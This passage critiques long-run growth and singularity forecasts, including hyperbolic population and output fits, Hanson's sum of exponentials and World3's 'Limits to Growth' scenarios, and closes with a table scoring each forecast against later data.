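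Naudé replaces the data altogether. He uses a "hard steps" model, in which an event needs k unlikely steps and the chance that all of them have happened by time t rises as t^k. He argues that the Industrial Revolution needed six. When he fits the usual estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1700, however, he gets k = 0.6. He concludes that the estimates are unreliable and draws a new series:

GDP(t) = GDP(1) + C·(t − 1)^6

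He chooses C so that the curve passes through the usual figures for AD 1 and 1700. The curve gives $681 billion for 1600 instead of $778 billion. He then says that the history of growth matches a model of how cancer develops. But that model is also a power of time, and he put the power into the series himself.

Naudé is right that most of the old estimates are filled-in values. But a series built on an exponent of six can't be evidence for six steps. It also lacks the slope he wanted, because the constant GDP(1) keeps the slope of log output against log time from exceeding about 4.3. The exponent also depends on counting time from AD 1, a date with no special meaning for the economy.

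### Where the count starts and where the data stop

The date of a mathematical singularity depends heavily on the latest data. If r = 2, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Historians cannot measure medieval growth precisely enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% a year, which puts the singularity 1,000 years away, from a rate of 0.08%, which puts it 1,250 years away.

Bellina and colleagues consider it "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable date for the singularity. They say that Charlemagne, with data up to 800, would have put it 300 years ahead, and Napoleon 30. This misreads von Foerster's thought experiment, in which 300 and 30 years were the errors in forecasting 2026. Von Foerster's forecasts close in on a fixed date, but in Bellina and colleagues' version the date keeps moving away, which is closer to what has happened since 1960.

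Their own estimates vary widely:

| Series | Year of infinity | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | 2058 | ± 18 years |
| Panov's turning points | 2016 | ± 3 years |
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 | ± 0.6 years |
| World output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 | ± 0.4 years |

Korotayev got 2029 and 2027 from the first two lists. Bellina and colleagues suggest that different fitting techniques probably explain the gap. For Modis's list, however, most of the gap comes from a dating error by Bellina and colleagues. Korotayev points out that Modis gives each milestone as a number of years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted back from 2020. They therefore place the invention of the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, and the rise of the internet in 2015, 20 years later than Modis did.

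Moving every event 20 years earlier moves the date of infinity from 2058 to 2038 and the forecast for the next milestone from 2045 to 2025.

The result also depends on a single gap, the 45 years between the last two milestones, which the curve is made to match. Each extra year in that gap delays the date at which the curve reaches infinity by almost two years. Modis dated those milestones at 50 and 5 years ago, which are round numbers.

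### Errors that all point the same way

Any curve fits any series if the modeller calls the leftover differences "error", as Roodman notes in his reply to Garfinkel. He adds that standard methods assume the errors are independent, so a curve that is too high in one period should be no more likely to be too high in the next. A curve with the wrong shape usually violates this assumption. Roodman's example is an S-curve that flattens in 1950 while the population keeps growing, so it is too low in every later year.

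The population curve that Bellina and colleagues fitted has the same fault. They force it through the true figure for 2020, but with the parameters they print, it is too high in each of these earlier years:

| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.8 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 1900 | 2.7 billion | 1.65 billion |
| 1960 | 4.0 billion | 3.0 billion |

The curve misses the population of 1960 by a billion people, so a seven-month margin of error on the date when it reaches infinity is meaningless.

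The paper also compares the fitted curves with recent growth. The population curve predicts an increase of 120 million people a year, while the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million a year. The paper says the estimate "aligns" with the data, although it is 60% too high.

The curve for world output also fails the check, because it requires growth of 7.2%, more than twice the observed rate of about 3%. The paper's prediction of about 3.6% looks closer, but it comes from a mistake in solving the equation dK/dt = νK^1.5, where K is output and ν sets the pace. The fitted solution belongs to dK/dt = 2νK^1.5, so the predicted growth rate has to be doubled.

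One remedy is to fit growth rates instead of levels. Naudé does this for world output since 1750, using a margin of error that allows for correlation between neighbouring years, and finds average growth of 1.84% a year. The method is sound, but an average cannot show whether growth sped up during those 273 years.

Running totals make correlated errors harder to see because they respond slowly to recent changes. Suppose that inventors file 100 patents in the first year and 5% more each year for 50 years, and that filings then stop growing. Ten years later, annual filings are 39% below their old trend, but the total ever filed is only 10% below its own trend. On a graph of all 60 years, the total would still appear to grow smoothly.

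Bellina and colleagues relate the total number of United States patents to the total number of technology codes. Both totals can only rise, so they would move together even if inventors had stopped combining technologies in new ways.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Better data would not solve every problem. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows logistically, initially at 5% a year. The table compares a ceiling of 100 with a ceiling of 10,000.

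| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 146 |
| 150 | 95 | 1,531 |

After 40 years, the values differ by 6%, which is less than the error in most historical series, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other.

In practice, the two ceilings are even harder to tell apart, because the growth rate is also unknown. If the curve with the lower ceiling starts at 5.17% a year instead of 5%, the two curves stay within 2% of each other for all 40 years. A slightly faster start with a much lower ceiling therefore fits the data almost equally well.

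Makarenko's forecast for digital data shows how large an error this can cause. The market research firm IDC later estimated that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020, which matches the exponential curve he rejected. The logistic curve he chose gave about 12 zettabytes.

### Three exponentials, one hyperbola, or three

Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman describe the long past with a single accelerating curve. Hanson divides it into eras of steady exponential growth. In a draft from May 2000, he uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, and combines the eras with this formula:

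C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one. The parameter a sets how abruptly the new economy takes over. If a = 1, the two outputs add up. A large a gives a sudden switch, and an a close to zero gives a very gradual one. In his best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Era | Doubling time of output | Becomes the larger part in |
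|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

One version of Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, and the other, a plain sum of four exponentials, has an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours Hanson's model, because both versions have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

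Hanson also ran an out-of-sample test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the plain sum predicts 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The version with gradual transitions, which he prefers, predicts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it puts the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

Growth since 2000 provides another test, and both versions overestimate it. In his preferred version, growth at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the old and new rates, which puts world economic growth at about 5.5% a year in 2020. The plain sum gives about 4.6%. The actual rate is about 3%.

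A singularity remains possible even if history is divided into eras of exponential growth. Hanson calculates that if the next transition resembles earlier ones, output will start doubling every one to two weeks, probably within a century. He generalises from only two or three transitions, and he writes in the December 2000 version that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change. Roodman adds that an economy doubling every week or two could reach the following transition within days and then double in seconds, so the series of exponentials would end in a singularity.

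Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds that population growth followed three separate hyperbolas, covering 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950, with transitions between them. The first transition lasts a thousand years and includes AD 1, the date whose population figure matters so much in Christiano's calculation. Transitions that long give a modeller a lot of freedom in fitting the curves to the data.

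Garfinkel doubts that the data support any long hyperbolic trend. He agrees that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this could have been a single transition rather than the continuation of an older pattern. He fitted this equation to population data from 10,000 BC to 1700:

(dP/dt)/P = a·P^b

P is population, and the feedback exponent r is 1 + b. Garfinkel found b to be roughly between −0.2 and 0.5, so r is between 0.8 and 1.5. At the lower end growth gradually slows, and at the upper end population reaches infinity in a finite time. Kremer's r = 2 lies outside this range, but Garfinkel puts little weight even on his own result because the data are poor.

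He also looked at radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to estimate how many people lived in a region. The dates show isolated bursts of growth, often near the start of intensive farming, followed by flat or falling population.

Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but argues that removing them takes away only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Other evidence remains, including clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. He thinks three exponentials fit that later period terribly, and they also need more parameters. A model with random shocks would produce bursts like those in the radiocarbon data by chance.

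Garfinkel replies that he would not expect a transition to follow a neat sum of exponentials. Potatoes, maize and other crops from the Americas also raised the population of the Old World after 1500, which could happen only once. In his view, foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that he would be surprised if a single equation described them all.

Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests the wrong claim, that b = 1, when any b above zero is enough for the model to reach infinity in finite time. Roodman's own estimate of b for world output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55. But he concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be over.

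Garfinkel has the better argument about the data, while Roodman has the better argument about what would follow from them. An interval that includes zero is compatible with either a singularity or no singularity. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the accelerating pattern a reasonable "(though ambiguous)" fit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should extend the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. More curve fitting is unlikely to settle this, because there will still be no census data for AD 1.

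### World3 after fifty years

Few models of civilisation have been compared with later data for as long as World3, which Donella Meadows and colleagues used for *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It links population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and long-lived pollution. As resources run down, industry needs more of its capital to extract what remains, so it has less to invest in new factories. In the "standard run", industrial output falls, food production and services follow, and the death rate rises. According to Naudé, industrial output and food in that run peak between 2000 and 2025, and pollution and population peak shortly afterwards.

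In *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008), the physicist Graham Turner compared three of the report's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted the data better than either a scenario with rapid technological improvement or one with a deliberately stabilised population and economy. After extending the comparison to 2010, Turner wrote in 2014 that the world economy and population appeared to be "on the cusp of collapse".

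Gaya Herrington got a different result in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), using newer data and a revised version of World3. The two scenarios closest to the data were one with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with rapid technological improvement, which ends in a milder decline. The standard run was no longer one of the two closest. Naudé cites Herrington as confirming that the world still tracks the standard run, but that was Turner's finding.

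In both of the scenarios that fit Herrington's data most closely, growth in industry and food stops within about a decade. However, the four scenarios she compared diverge much more after 2020 than before it, and almost all her data come from the earlier years, when the scenarios were hard to tell apart. World3 has the same problem as the logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

Arjuna Nebel and colleagues then adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better, in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). The new version still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This shows that a collapse is compatible with the data so far, but it is not another successful forecast, because Nebel and colleagues used those data to set the parameters.

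The modeller Rodrigo Castro made the central objection in a 2012 reply to Turner, arguing that claims of imminent collapse are premature if they rest on simulations like this one. The comparisons cover decades of growth, but the disputed part of World3 is what happens when growth ends. Data from the growth phase count against scenarios that had already departed from them, such as early stabilisation, but do not confirm the mechanism of collapse, which has not yet visibly affected world totals.

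In *Models of Doom* (1973), critics at the University of Sussex found that adding steady technical progress to the parts of World3 that lacked it postponed the collapse indefinitely. Defenders could fairly answer that progress costs money and may arrive too late. But the predicted collapse then depends on an assumption about technology, and the model's match with fifty years of population and output data does little to test that assumption.

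The same assumption limits what World3 can show about a singularity. Its users choose how fast technology improves in each scenario, and the model does not include machines that improve themselves.

### How the forecasts have fared

Few of the models in the table have passed a demanding test.

| Model | Proxy | Data span | Fitted parameters | Out-of-sample test | Dated forecast | Outcome so far |
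|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | Time of Christ to 1958 | 3 | Later population figures | Infinity in 2026.87 ± 5.5 years | Close until the 1990s, then far too high |
| Hanson | World output | 2 million BC to 2000 | 8 | Data after 1900: 35-fold or 22-fold growth forecast, 37-fold observed | Much faster growth, probably within a century | No new era; growth slower than either version implies |
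| Roodman | World output | 10,000 BC to 2019 | r ≈ 1.5, size of shocks and others | Repeated forecasts of the next observation; errors in both directions | Median date of infinity 2047 | Growth about 3%, against almost 10% on a smooth path |
| Korotayev | Modis's 27 milestones | 10 billion years | 2 | Modis's later count | Infinity in 2029 | Four or five new milestones expected since 2000; Modis counts none |
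| Bellina and colleagues | Population | 1000 to 2020 | 1, with the curve forced through 2020 | Growth from 2020 to 2023 | Infinity in 2084 | Predicted growth 60% too high |
| Huebner | Inventions per head | End of the Dark Ages to the 20th century | Bell curve | None | 90% of technology's limit by 2018 | Nobody can observe the limit |
| Makarenko | Digital data | 2006 to 2012 | 3 | IDC's later estimate | About 12 zettabytes in 2020 | About 64 zettabytes |
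| Dolgonosov | International patent filings | From 1998 | 2, plus a guessed loss rate | None | Plateau near 287,000 a year | 275,900 in 2025, but the printed formula contains a mistake |
| Lahoz-Beltra | Internet's data and electricity use | Starting values for 2013 | None | Later electricity figures | All the world's electricity by 2062 | Data centres used about 1.7% in 2025; his straight line gives 26% |
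| World3, standard run | Population, output, food, resources, pollution | 1900 to 1970 | Dozens, many set by judgement | Turner to 2010; Herrington to about 2020 | Output and food peak between 2000 and 2025 | Good match to 2010, weaker since; world output still growing |
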